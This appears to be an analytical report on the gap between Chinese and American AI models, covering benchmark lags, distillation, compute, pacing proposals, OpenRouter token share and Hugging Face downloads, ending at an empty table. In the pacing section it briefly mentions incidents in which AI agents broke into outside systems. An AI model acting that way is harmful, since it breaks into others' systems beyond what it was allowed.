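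Whether the shorter lag means a smaller gap depends on how fast the frontier was moving. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports two AISI estimates of the doubling time for cyber time horizons at an 80% success rate, eight months as of November 2025 and 4.7 months as of February 2026. At the older rate, a lag of 6 to 10 months means that the leader could handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the open models could. At the newer rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. By these estimates, the open models' lag fell by two or three months, but the gap in task length did not shrink.

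That comparison may be too harsh. The 4.7-month estimate covers the whole period since late 2024, so it differs from the earlier figure partly because it corrects it. If horizons were already doubling every 4.7 months in 2025, the leader's advantage was 2.4 to 4.4 times then and has since shrunk.

The American models that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched all date from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Kimi K3 had not repeated them by late July, when UK AISI and CAISI found it well behind the leading American models. The four-month figure shows how quickly an open model reached February's level, but how long one will take to reach April's level was still unknown in late July.

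### Estimates from the autumn of 2026

The newest figures for the gap in general capability differ widely. Bloomberg Intelligence had the gap at its smallest yet in September. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* attributes its figure to a Mozilla report. By 27 November the same site was reporting a possible lag of up to nine months (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

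The gap grew most on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places on 8 December. MiniMax's M4, the best Chinese model, was 12th with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January, the gap between the two countries' best models was four points.

Part of that increase comes from changes to the index. Its fifth version gives 60% of the weight to unpublished questions and 55% to complex agent tasks. Huxiu thinks this weighting exposed Chinese models' weaknesses in scientific research and software engineering. Kimi K3 scored 57 points in July, which would comfortably have put it in December's top ten if the scale had stayed the same. The last part of the increase, from 12 points to 18, is better evidence of a change in the models themselves. It happened in a little over a month, as the best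 American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

The same index had favoured China in July, when agents and short coding problems made up more than half of it. Lines fitted by scaling01 put Chinese models 2.9 months behind on that index and projected that they would overtake American models in late 2027. On the ECI, the same method gave a lag of 6.1 months and no overtaking. So a heavy weight on coding roughly halved the measured lag when the tasks were short and public. The December version still gives agents heavy weight, but its tasks are longer and more private. The Chinese models do badly on it, so the weight given to coding is not enough to tell whether a ranking favours one side.

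### How far behind Mythos Preview?

Disputes over Anthropic's Mythos Preview have added to the confusion. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but limited access, and Epoch had no ECI score for it. Outsiders converted a score that Anthropic had published on its own version of the index. scaling01 estimated 161, with a 90% range of 158 to 166, and two other estimates were 161 and 161.5. K3's early score was 155.5, so the gap was about five and a half points. Subtracting K3's newer score of 157.3 from the old Mythos estimate would make the gap look smaller. But Epoch's revision also raised Fable 5 from 160 to 162.5, and would probably have raised Mythos too.

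Most of the disagreement is about the gap measured in months. The usual lag is backward-looking: it measures how long ago American models reached the level of a current Chinese model. Mythos therefore doesn't affect K3's lag, which is measured against much weaker American models from February and March. A forward-looking lag is the time China will need to match the best American model. The two lags are equal if both countries improve steadily at the same rate, but the forward-looking lag is longer after a sudden American jump.

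On scaling01's trend line, Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level on 7 March 2027, eleven months after its announcement, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. Individual labs have steeper trends, which put Moonshot there on 23 December 2026 and Z.ai on 31 December. Two people may therefore agree on every score even if one says China is five months behind and the other says eleven. The eleven-month figure is a forecast, however, and assumes that labs can keep up their recent pace.

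RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, a commentary from spring 2025, forecast that China would match American capabilities by the end of the year. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese model was still 8.6 points behind on Epoch's revised scores, a lag of nearly seven months. The commentary's other main claim, that the larger American advantage lay in computing power, has held up better.

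### Models that nobody outside can use

The lag between released models also leaves out models that labs have finished but not released. The blogger scaling01, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the company's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Chinese labs may have similar delays, but outsiders know less about them. Scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month to the true gap.

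A forum discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, shows how much this can change the estimated gap. It opens with an estimate of under two months, based on Kimi K2.6 narrowly beating Opus 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis index two months after Opus came out. It also includes an estimate of about six months, on the grounds that Anthropic already had Mythos in February and Moonshot probably released K2.6 within weeks of finishing it. The six-week delay explains only part of the difference between these estimates, and the rest depends on how far ahead of Opus 4.6 one thinks Mythos was.

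Delays can also make China appear to catch up when it hasn't. When an American lab holds a model back, the measured American frontier stays where it is, and every new Chinese release narrows the measured gap. In July, scaling01 suspected that this explained much of K3's apparent success, since the rules for releasing frontier models were unclear. This was speculation, but OpenAI did later hold back. Parrack's analysis for the research group Forethought, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), lists failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release that together delayed the company by weeks to months.

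Whether unreleased models should count depends on the question. A government that wants to know which country could first develop a dangerous capability has to count them, because a lab can use its own model as soon as training ends. They don't matter to a company that is looking for a model to buy.

### How much do Chinese labs depend on American models?

If Chinese labs learn from American models' answers, part of their progress is borrowed, and the lag depends on whether they keep their access. The public evidence comes mostly from the American companies. SCSP collects Anthropic's allegations that operators linked to four Chinese firms used fraudulent accounts to gather answers from Claude:

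| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

The figures are minimums and cover different periods, and nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed them. Anthropic also alleges that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. If so, MiniMax was following frontier model releases very closely.

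The number of exchanges attributed to a lab doesn't translate simply into capability. Anthropic attributes more than eight times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored about a point higher on the ECI than Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, released two weeks later. A few well-chosen exchanges may teach a model more than millions of routine ones, and labs may also have distilled OpenAI's or Google's models. SCSP itself cautions that benchmark scores can't separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese labs' own engineering.

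scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the speed of progress, and found that Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some time between August and October 2025. But the blogger also offers other explanations. Following is easier than leading, labs can train for tests that everyone watches, and the comparison picked out the two fastest-growing Chinese labs. mtslive, in *America First*, is sure that K3 borrowed something from American models but adds that American labs have adopted several techniques pioneered in China. Borrowing goes both ways, though American labs can take Chinese methods from published papers and weights without needing an account.

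### Computing power

When two countries' models have the same score, the country that can run far more copies gets more use from its model. Estimates of the American advantage in computing power vary partly because they compare different things.

| What is compared | American advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One very large data centre in each country | about 14 times | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
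| All AI computing power in each country | about 9 times | Parrack |
| A leading lab in each country | about 3.5 times | Parrack |
| One year's spending, Anthropic against MiniMax and Z.ai combined | more than 10 times | Epoch AI |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026). Epoch estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. A comparison of single sites is weak evidence about a whole country's capacity, and Chinese labs have also rented computing power abroad. In the last row, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a lab short of computing power has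 a strong reason to use it more efficiently, as DeepSeek did.

Parrack estimates that the 3.5-fold advantage between labs makes research about 1.9 times as fast, because doubling experiments doesn't double discoveries. This estimate applies only when the two labs are equally capable, and the ECI record is consistent with that restriction. In the year to 31 July 2026, the best American score rose by 15.0 points and the best Chinese score by 12.6, a ratio of only 1.2. If Parrack's figure is about right, followers must be making up most of their disadvantage in some other way, whether by distillation or by trying only what has already worked for the leader.

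More computing power also lets a country run more AI workers. Parrack argues that even if Chinese models became just as capable, the United States could still deploy about nine times as many. The cost per task also matters. AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for the older American model it matched, on tasks that both always solved. By December, an American model could be the cheaper one. Huxiu gives an average cost per task of $5.08 for Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index, and $1.01 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 57. OpenAI had released cheaper models by then, while AISI had compared GLM-5.2 with an expensive flagship.

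### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

In late November 2026, two of the fastest-improving labs had setbacks. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Business Times, cites people familiar with the matter who said Z.ai had missed its November target for releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One of them attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic.

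A new American rule could delay it further. Since 19 November, companies have needed a licence to give Chinese firms large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, by the end of the year. According to the same source, the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November the company released the much smaller GLM-5.4 instead. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to increase from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

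A longer wait between releases raises the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as the last. Suppose Moonshot were China's only lab and every release arrived four months behind. With six months between releases, the lag would rise from four months to ten and average seven. With a year between releases, it would rise from four months to sixteen and average ten. Other labs' models would fill some of the gaps between Moonshot's releases, unless the same rule slowed them all.

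The evidence is limited because the sources are anonymous, Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, and a lab that is late for ordinary technical reasons might prefer to blame Washington. Moonshot's forecast also assumes a complete loss of access. Still, the missed date makes it less likely that Z.ai will match Mythos Preview by 31 December, the date its earlier trend implied.

### What if American labs slowed down?

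The lag in months features prominently in arguments about whether American labs can slow down for safety. After a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, called for "pacing" the frontier. Parrack defines this as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the computing power labs use for it, while continuing to deploy AI. A common objection is that a lead of a few months is too short to allow pacing.

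In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (1 December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer replied that the more useful question was what the gap would be if American labs slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own chips, talent and data. The other part comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, returning staff and the use of American models in research. If the second part is large, slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones. They single out distillation because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to prevent.

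Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the split. Assume that both countries now gain 14 ECI points a year and that China is 5 points behind. Assume too that the borrowed share of Chinese progress slows in step with American progress. China would then draw level after:

| Borrowed share of Chinese progress | American labs at half speed | American labs stop completely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 4 months |
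| Half | 17 months | 9 months |
| Three quarters | 34 months | 17 months |

The shares are invented, since nobody has a reliable estimate of the real one, but the range supports the post's main point. The same 5-point gap could last four months or nearly three years, and it's impossible to know which from today's lag.

However, the table is probably too optimistic about the early part of a slowdown. A Chinese lab that trails by 5 points can keep learning from existing American models until it has nearly caught up, even if no new ones appear. Dependence on American models would then do more to stop China from overtaking than to stop it from drawing level. That makes safeguards against distillation more important than the slowdown, at least at first. mtslive is more hopeful and expects that slowing American labs would probably slow open models elsewhere too.

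Theft could also erase the American lead in capability. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, cites a security start-up that took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts in July, and argues that a hostile state could steal much more. A stolen model would erase the lead at any pace of research, so the risk of theft is a poor argument against slowing down. Harjas and Parrack both think it favours a slower pace, which would give labs time to improve their security. A thief would still need enough computing power to run the model widely, and the United States would keep its advantage in computing power.

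If Chinese scores rise by much less than 14 points a year once distillation becomes harder, distillation probably accounted for a large share of the earlier gains. GLM-5.5 will be an early test. But the chip rule took effect while safeguards against distillation were improving, so slow progress by Chinese labs in 2027 could result from either.

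## Reading token share

Buyers don't always choose the most capable model. The token shares the press cites to show which models they choose come mostly from one company, OpenRouter.

### What OpenRouter counts

OpenRouter lets programmers send requests to hundreds of models from different developers through one account and a single API. It passes on the prices of the companies that run the models and earns its money from a 5.5% fee on the credit users buy. SiliconANGLE reports that more than 10 million developers and companies use it, including Nvidia and Zoom. Stripe, the payments company, has agreed to buy OpenRouter.

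OpenRouter's public rankings add up the tokens each model reads and writes. Its *LLM Rankings* page leaves out requests that users keep private and lists the free and paid versions of a model separately. OpenRouter warns there that the rankings measure adoption rather than quality, and that tokens are not a count of requests, users or spending.

OpenRouter's data probably overrepresent customers who watch prices closely. Companies that like to compare models and switch often have good reason to pay for an intermediary. A company that only wants Claude has little reason to do so.

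### The rise of Chinese models

OpenRouter itself and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz produced the first large study of these data, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). It covers more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers could not see the text of the conversations, only records such as the model used, the number of tokens and the customer's billing country. More than half the use came from outside the United States.

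Chinese open-weight models had as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. They averaged 13.0% over the year, slightly less than the 13.7% for open-weight models from the rest of the world. Closed models from outside China had about 70%. Aubakirova and colleagues thought that open models had reached an equilibrium at roughly 30% of tokens.

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Weekly volume rose from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion over the same period. Closed models lost most of their share but processed about 15 times as many tokens in the later week.

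凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) reports that seven of the ten most-used developers of open-weight models are Chinese, and that together they had 83% of open-weight tokens over the year and 87% in the last eight weeks.

The leading models change quickly. DeepSeek's share of open-weight tokens fell to 17% in March, when MiniMax overtook it, and reached 65% in November, according to 爱范儿's account of the same data. Meta's Llama models once had a third of open-weight use and now have less than 0.1%. In November, 84% of all tokens went to models less than three months old. This turnover weakens the argument that wide use of an open model gives its developer lasting influence, at least among OpenRouter's customers.

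American companies also moved to Chinese models. CNBC reported in July 2026 that Chinese models had received more than 30% of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter every week since 8 February, peaking at 46%. The average was 11% over the previous 12 months and 4.5% in the first half of 2025. Figures from Vercel, another platform that gives developers access to many models, provide some support. According to Quartz (2026), Vercel's head of agentic infrastructure told CNBC that in the first full week after GLM-5.2's launch, the model's daily tokens grew about 27-fold and the number of customers using it grew about 80-fold.

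### A share of what?

On 23 November, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Chinese models had processed 111.16 trillion tokens in a week and American models 19.21 trillion. Chinese models therefore had 85% of the two countries' combined total, but only 53% of the 210 trillion tokens OpenRouter processed that week.

The remaining 80 trillion tokens are missing, apparently because the two national totals cover only the nine most-used models. An earlier report in the same series, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), gives Chinese models 61.2 trillion tokens for the week of 7 to 13 September, up 7.9%, which implies 56.7 trillion the week before. The seven Chinese models in the top nine of OpenRouter's own ranking for that previous week add up to the same 56.7 trillion. That total excludes Xiaomi's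 MiMo-V2.5, which came tenth with 2.35 trillion.

As estimates of China's share in November, 53% is too low because it leaves out every Chinese model below ninth place, and 85% is too high because American use is spread over more models, most of which don't make the top nine. Closed models, which are mostly American, had at least 22% of tokens in November, or about 46 trillion in the week to 22 November. The 19 trillion tokens from American models in the top nine can't be much more than half of that, and are probably well under half.

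A better estimate combines two of OpenRouter's figures. If open-weight models had 78% of all tokens in late November and the seven Chinese developers had 87% of open-weight tokens, those developers had about 68% of all tokens. This leaves out closed Chinese models and small Chinese developers, so the total Chinese share was probably a little higher.

| What the percentage measures | Period in 2026 | Chinese share |
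|---|---|---|
| Chinese models in the top nine, out of all tokens | Week to 22 November | 53% |
| Chinese models in the top nine, out of the top nine's tokens | Week to 22 November | 85% |
| Seven Chinese developers, out of open-weight tokens | Last eight weeks of the study | 87% |
| The same seven developers, out of all tokens (estimate) | Week of 23 November | 68% |

The ATOM Report, a study of open models, gives a Chinese share of 72.7% for January 2026, but this is also a share of open-model tokens only. If open models still had 31% of all tokens in January, as they had at the start of December, Chinese open models had about 23% of the platform's tokens. China's share roughly tripled during the year, but comparing the 72.7% directly with November's 68% would suggest that it fell.

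Counting only the top nine also distorts weekly changes. Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, reported that Chinese models' tokens rose by 51% in the second week of October, to 86.74 trillion. That is an increase of 29 trillion tokens, while the whole platform grew by 6 trillion. Some customers must have moved from other models, but a model that climbs from tenth place to ninth also adds its entire volume to its country's total. Chu's article, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also describes the platform's 172 trillion tokens that week as the amount AI models processed worldwide.

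The figures for American companies also conflict. 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* put Chinese models' share of their tokens at a record of about 58%, after a brief spike to 63% in the first week of July. Fortune (2026) dates the 58% to mid-July. CNBC's 7 July article gave a peak of 46%, so a few days of growth can't easily explain the difference. The two counts may define a US company differently or include different models. Chinese models almost certainly had between a third and two-thirds of these companies' tokens by the summer, and their share had risen steeply since January.

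### Agents that reread their work

A token share doesn't measure how much work each model did, even with the right denominator. Software agents now send most of the tokens on OpenRouter, and they use far more than people do.

An agent works in steps, such as running a command and reading the result. A language model doesn't retain earlier requests, so the agent usually resends its instructions, files and earlier results at each step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens of text. The first request contains 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the hundredth 100,000. After 100 steps, the agent has produced and collected 100,000 tokens, but the model has processed about 5 million.

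If a weaker model needs 200 steps for the same job, it processes about 20 million tokens, four times as many for twice the steps. If both models did the same amount of useful work, the weaker one would therefore have 80% of the tokens. A high token share can partly reflect inefficiency, but not only that, since customers who noticed a model wasting their time and money would presumably leave.

OpenRouter classifies accounts' access keys as agentic or human using seven signals, including how often they call tools and how quickly requests follow one another. In October, agentic keys averaged 112 turns per conversation and 86,200 tokens per request, compared with 6 turns and about 3,500 tokens for human keys. In November, agentic keys accounted for 79% of tokens and 54% of spending, but only 21% of requests. The labels are based on behaviour, so a person may be closely supervising a key labelled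 agentic.

Most of the text that agents send back has already been processed by the model's host. The host can cache the results and reuse them, which saves a great deal of computing. It charges less for cached tokens, but the rankings count them the same as other input tokens. On OpenRouter, an uncached input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one on average, and an output token costs 28 times as much.

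爱范儿 reports that 91% of agents' input came from the cache in November, up from 55% at the end of 2025. Input makes up about 99% of agents' tokens, so of every 100 tokens, about 90 are cached input, 9 are ordinary input and 1 is output. If a cached token costs one unit, an ordinary input token costs 8 and an output token costs 28. The 100 tokens then cost 190 units, with cached input accounting for slightly less than half. If only 55% of input were cached, 100 tokens would cost about 440 units.

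Caching also explains much of the fall in prices on the platform. The average price of a million paid tokens fell 84%, from $0.88 in early January to $0.14 in late November. OpenRouter attributes 33 points of the fall to caching, 28 to the move to open-weight models and 16 to the growing share of input, according to 凤凰网科技. New models with lower prices contributed only about 3 points. Paid tokens grew 52-fold over those months, while spending grew 8.4-fold.

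The amount of text in a token varies between developers because each has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenRouter's *Daily token totals for top 50 models* cautions that counts from different providers are not directly comparable. If one tokenizer cuts a document into 1,000 tokens and another cuts it into 1,300, two models with these tokenizers that read equal amounts of text would appear to have 43% and 57% of the use. That difference matters in a close race, but it is much too small to explain China's lead in tokens.

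### Free models, price cuts and automatic choices

A developer can raise its place in the rankings by offering its model for free. In the week to 6 September, two of OpenRouter's top ten entries were free versions of MiniMax's M3 (5.02 trillion tokens) and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (3.64 trillion). Free use made up about 9% of the Chinese tokens in the top nine and 22% of the American ones, so it inflated the American total proportionally more that week. It may inflate the Chinese total more in other weeks, especially when a Chinese lab launches a model with a free trial.

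People using a model for free may leave when the free period ends. OpenRouter limits how many free requests a customer can make and considers free models unsuitable for most commercial products, so tokens from free use are weak evidence that businesses depend on a model. Free use does give developers a chance to win customers who later pay.

Price cuts increase usage of American models too. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had announced an 80% price cut that summer for its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna. By early September, Luna was second on OpenRouter with 12.9 trillion tokens a week, 66% more than the week before. Part of China's token lead may therefore come from having more cheap models, and American labs can offer more of those without publishing any weights.

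Automatic routing probably distorts token share less than OpenRouter's name suggests. A customer normally chooses the model, and OpenRouter chooses among the companies that host it. A setting that sends each request to the cheapest host changes which company gets paid but not the model's token count. The exceptions are optional services that also choose the model. The Auto Router picks one for each prompt from a range that includes paid models, and another router picks only among free ones.

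However, customers can program their own software to choose models automatically. A company's agents may use a cheap model for routine steps and call an expensive one when they get stuck. Lindy moved its requests from Claude to DeepSeek through a single business decision. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) argues that agents given a free choice send most tokens to models that are good enough and far cheaper, but notes that the data can't show whether this is efficient or whether someone else bears the consequences of the mistakes. Token share is a poor measure of how many people prefer a model when a few programmers' settings direct trillions of tokens.

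### The use that OpenRouter doesn't see

OpenRouter handled a tiny share of the world's tokens in late 2025. In early November, it processed fewer than 5 trillion a week, less than 1% of the combined figures for Google, OpenAI's API and China. Google said in October that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 300 trillion a week. OpenAI reported 6 billion a minute for its API alone that month, or about 60 trillion a week. China's National Data Administration had reported more than 30 trillion a day for the whole country, including ByteDance, at the end of June, or about 210 trillion a week.

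The comparison is rough, because the dates differ and Google's total includes features in its own products, whose users never chose a model. It also leaves out ChatGPT, Anthropic and many others. OpenRouter's weekly volume has since grown about 39-fold, so its share has probably risen. If the other three totals had grown tenfold, OpenRouter's volume would now equal about 3% of their combined total. Tenfold is an assumption, but most of the world's AI use would still be outside OpenRouter even if they had grown much less.

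Ramp, which handles business spending, found that in July 2026 only 6.1% of its AI-buying customers paid for platforms that serve models, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated what American businesses bought. Chinese models could therefore account for most of the tokens on OpenRouter even if most American companies never paid for one.

Much of the use that OpenRouter doesn't capture is American, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude subscriptions and most large companies' contracts with the labs. But OpenRouter also misses Chinese apps such as Doubao and customers who use DeepSeek's own API.

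It also misses every open-weight model that people run on their own machines, which biases its count against open release. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, raised this objection when OpenRouter's 2025 data appeared to show small models losing popularity. Models with fewer than 15 billion parameters can run on ordinary computers, so their users have less need to rent them. The bias is smaller for large models, because few customers own the hardware to run them. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that some users host Chinese models themselves, but many pay hosting companies to keep their data in the United States.

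Nobody has a reliable count of self-hosted tokens, so it's unclear how far they offset the American use missing from OpenRouter's data. That data is good evidence about developers who shop around for models. It can also show that Chinese open-weight models have gained real users, but not what share of all users they have.

### From tokens to money

Because token prices differ so much, the country with fewer tokens may still receive more money. One pair of figures from OpenRouter's data gives Chinese models 18 trillion tokens a week in June 2026 and American models about 5.5 trillion. Park lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $5. If every token cost the same as one of these, then

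Chinese models: 18 million × $0.14 = $2.5 million a week

American models: 5.5 million × $5 = $27.5 million a week

where 18 million and 5.5 million are the numbers of millions of tokens. Customers would spend about eleven times as much on American models, although they sent Chinese models more than three times as many tokens.

The direction of this result is fairly safe, since American models receive more money whenever their tokens cost on average more than 3.3 times as much as Chinese ones. The size is less certain, because the calculation treats all tokens as uncached input and prices each country's tokens as if they all went to a single model. The two volumes also probably count only the leading models, since Digital Today gives a platform total of 47.1 trillion tokens for the week to 15 June, twice their sum. GPT-5.5 ranked 13th that week, so if the American total covers only the top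 nine models, the example applies GPT-5.5's price to 5.5 trillion tokens that all went to other models.

The example's prices are also too high overall. Its customers pay $30 million for 23.5 trillion tokens, or $1.28 per million. OpenRouter's actual average had already fallen to $0.88 in January and fell much further by November.

爱范儿 reports that in November, after caching and with output included, customers paid an average of about $0.02 per million tokens for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $0.59 for Claude Opus 5.5. Both prices are far below list price, but Claude cost nearly 30 times as much. At these prices and the June volumes, spending on American models would be nine times spending on Chinese models, so correcting for caching barely changes the ratio.

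Choosing two such different models has a much larger effect. American labs also sell cheap models, and some Chinese labs sell fairly expensive ones. In April, CodeSOTA estimated an average price for each developer's mix of models and put Google's at $1.16 per million tokens, below Xiaomi's $1.45 and Z.ai's $1.88. Anthropic's was $7.78 and DeepSeek's $0.31. Anthropic had 12.3% of the tokens and 45.8% of the estimated spending. Adding up each country's developers gives the United States about 78% of the spending and China 22%, or 3.5 to one. CodeSOTA's prices average well over $2 per million, which is too high, probably because they leave out much of the discount for cached input.

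OpenRouter's data on what customers paid show a similar ratio. In November, closed models accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending but about a quarter of tokens, so a token from a closed model cost roughly ten times as much as one from an open model.

| Volumes | Prices | Spending on American models for each dollar on Chinese ones |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | List prices of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash | $10.90 |
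| June 2026 | Prices paid for Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in November | $9.00 |
| April 2026 | CodeSOTA's average for each developer | $3.50 |
| November 2026 | OpenRouter's spending records, closed models against open ones | Just under $3 |

The last row compares release methods instead of countries, so Nvidia's open models count against the American side and closed Chinese models such as Qwen4-Max count for it. Still, three to one is a much better estimate for OpenRouter than eleven to one. It also fits what Justin Summerville, an OpenRouter analyst, told CNBC, which is that open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. At 90% less, the June volumes give a ratio of 3.1 to one, while at 60% less, users would have spent more on Chinese models than on American ones.

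The split between tokens and money is clearest in programming. In October and November, DeepSeek's latest V4.1 Flash handled 33% of the tokens customers used to write software. Claude Opus 5.5 handled 3.5% of the tokens but accounted for 27% of the spending. Customers are evidently willing to pay 30 times the price for some work, as the case for closed release predicts.

But closed labs are losing some of that premium business. Anthropic's share of spending on programming fell from 76% in January to 39% in November. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek together had 34% in November, up from 4% a year earlier. Because these are shares of spending, free trials and cheap rereading can't explain the Chinese labs' gain. Some of Anthropic's lost share also went to other American labs.

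Some of the money spent on Chinese open-weight models goes to rival hosts. Fifty companies offer the latest V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter, at average prices from $0.0064 to $0.107 per million tokens. The tokens count as Chinese whichever company the customer pays.

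## Reading downloads, derived models and use in research

OpenRouter's data leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. Those companies usually download the models from Hugging Face, which leaves a record, so analysts count downloads and derived models to find use that marketplaces miss. China leads on both measures, almost entirely because of Alibaba's Qwen. American models are still used more in scientific papers, another sign of influence.

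### How Hugging Face counts a download

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site measures a model's downloads by counting requests for certain files, by default a small one called config.json that describes the model's design. Counting every file would inflate the total, because a large model can consist of dozens of files.

This rule counts requests, even when no one downloads the model. A HEAD request, which asks for a file's details without its contents, counts as much as a full one. Software that checks for a newer version each time it starts can therefore add to the total without downloading the model again. A start-up whose automatic tests load a small model 200 times a day adds about 6,000 downloads a month, while a bank that downloads a model once and copies it to 500 servers adds one.

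Hugging Face counts dataset downloads more strictly than model downloads. Its *Datasets Download Stats* says that everything one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes counts as a single download. For models, only the publisher can work out the number of separate users, using request logs that cost extra, according to the site's *Hub documentation*.

Even all-time download totals can fall. In June 2026, a user who recorded them daily found that the total for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B had dropped by 1.7 million, or 8.6%, in five days. DeepSeek V4 Pro's had dropped by 10.4%. Hugging Face's staff replied in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* that this was a known issue they were working on.

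### The ATOM Report

The most careful comparison of countries is in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). It covers about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT and leaves out other kinds, such as image generators. Hugging Face gave Lambert and Brand monthly figures for the leading developers up to July 2025, and they have recorded the totals daily since then. They assign each model to the place where its developer is headquartered.

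| Developer's home | Total downloads by March 2025 | Total downloads by March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |
| All three | 339 million | 2.04 billion | 6 times |

China passed the United States in downloads in late July 2025 and had 56% of the total by March 2026. Qwen had 942 million downloads, or 82% of China's. The other Chinese labs together had about 208 million, less than a third of the American figure.

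The sixfold growth may be somewhat exaggerated. Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from the later data, so the March 2025 total excludes such spikes, while the downloads added after July may include them. The change of method doesn't explain why China took the lead, since China was already 23 million downloads ahead at the end of July.

Broader counts give China a smaller share. Hugging Face (2026) put Chinese models at 41% of downloads over the past year, while in the ATOM data they account for about 62% of the increase in downloads from March 2025 to March 2026. Hugging Face counts every kind of model, and about half of the site's all-time downloads are of models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear home country. The ATOM figure better reflects competition between the main labs, but it overstates China's share of all downloads.

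Companies' own announcements need more care. In August 2026 Alibaba said that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads, and Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, compared that with Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. But CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, pointed out that Alibaba's total includes other platforms, such as China's ModelScope. On Hugging Face alone, Qwen had 2.045 billion downloads, which is 4.9 times Google's figure rather than the 7.2 times implied by Alibaba's total. Rai also describes the 3 billion as six months of downloads, while CCPIT calls it cumulative.

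Such totals probably depend heavily on how downloads are counted. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses a more precise measure than the site's raw counts. A later version of the paper covers 851,000 models and finds 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. By the site's raw count, Qwen had almost as many in roughly the first seven months of 2026. Downloads have grown quickly, but growth probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

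### Small models dominate the totals

Among Hugging Face models that state their size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and those above 100 billion for only about 1%, according to theCUBE Research. Frontier models therefore barely affect the total. Lambert and Brand's list leaves out many of the tiny specialised models, but models below 10 billion parameters still account for about three-quarters of its downloads.

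Their figures for 23 May 2026 show how much the leader depends on size:

| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Downloads | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
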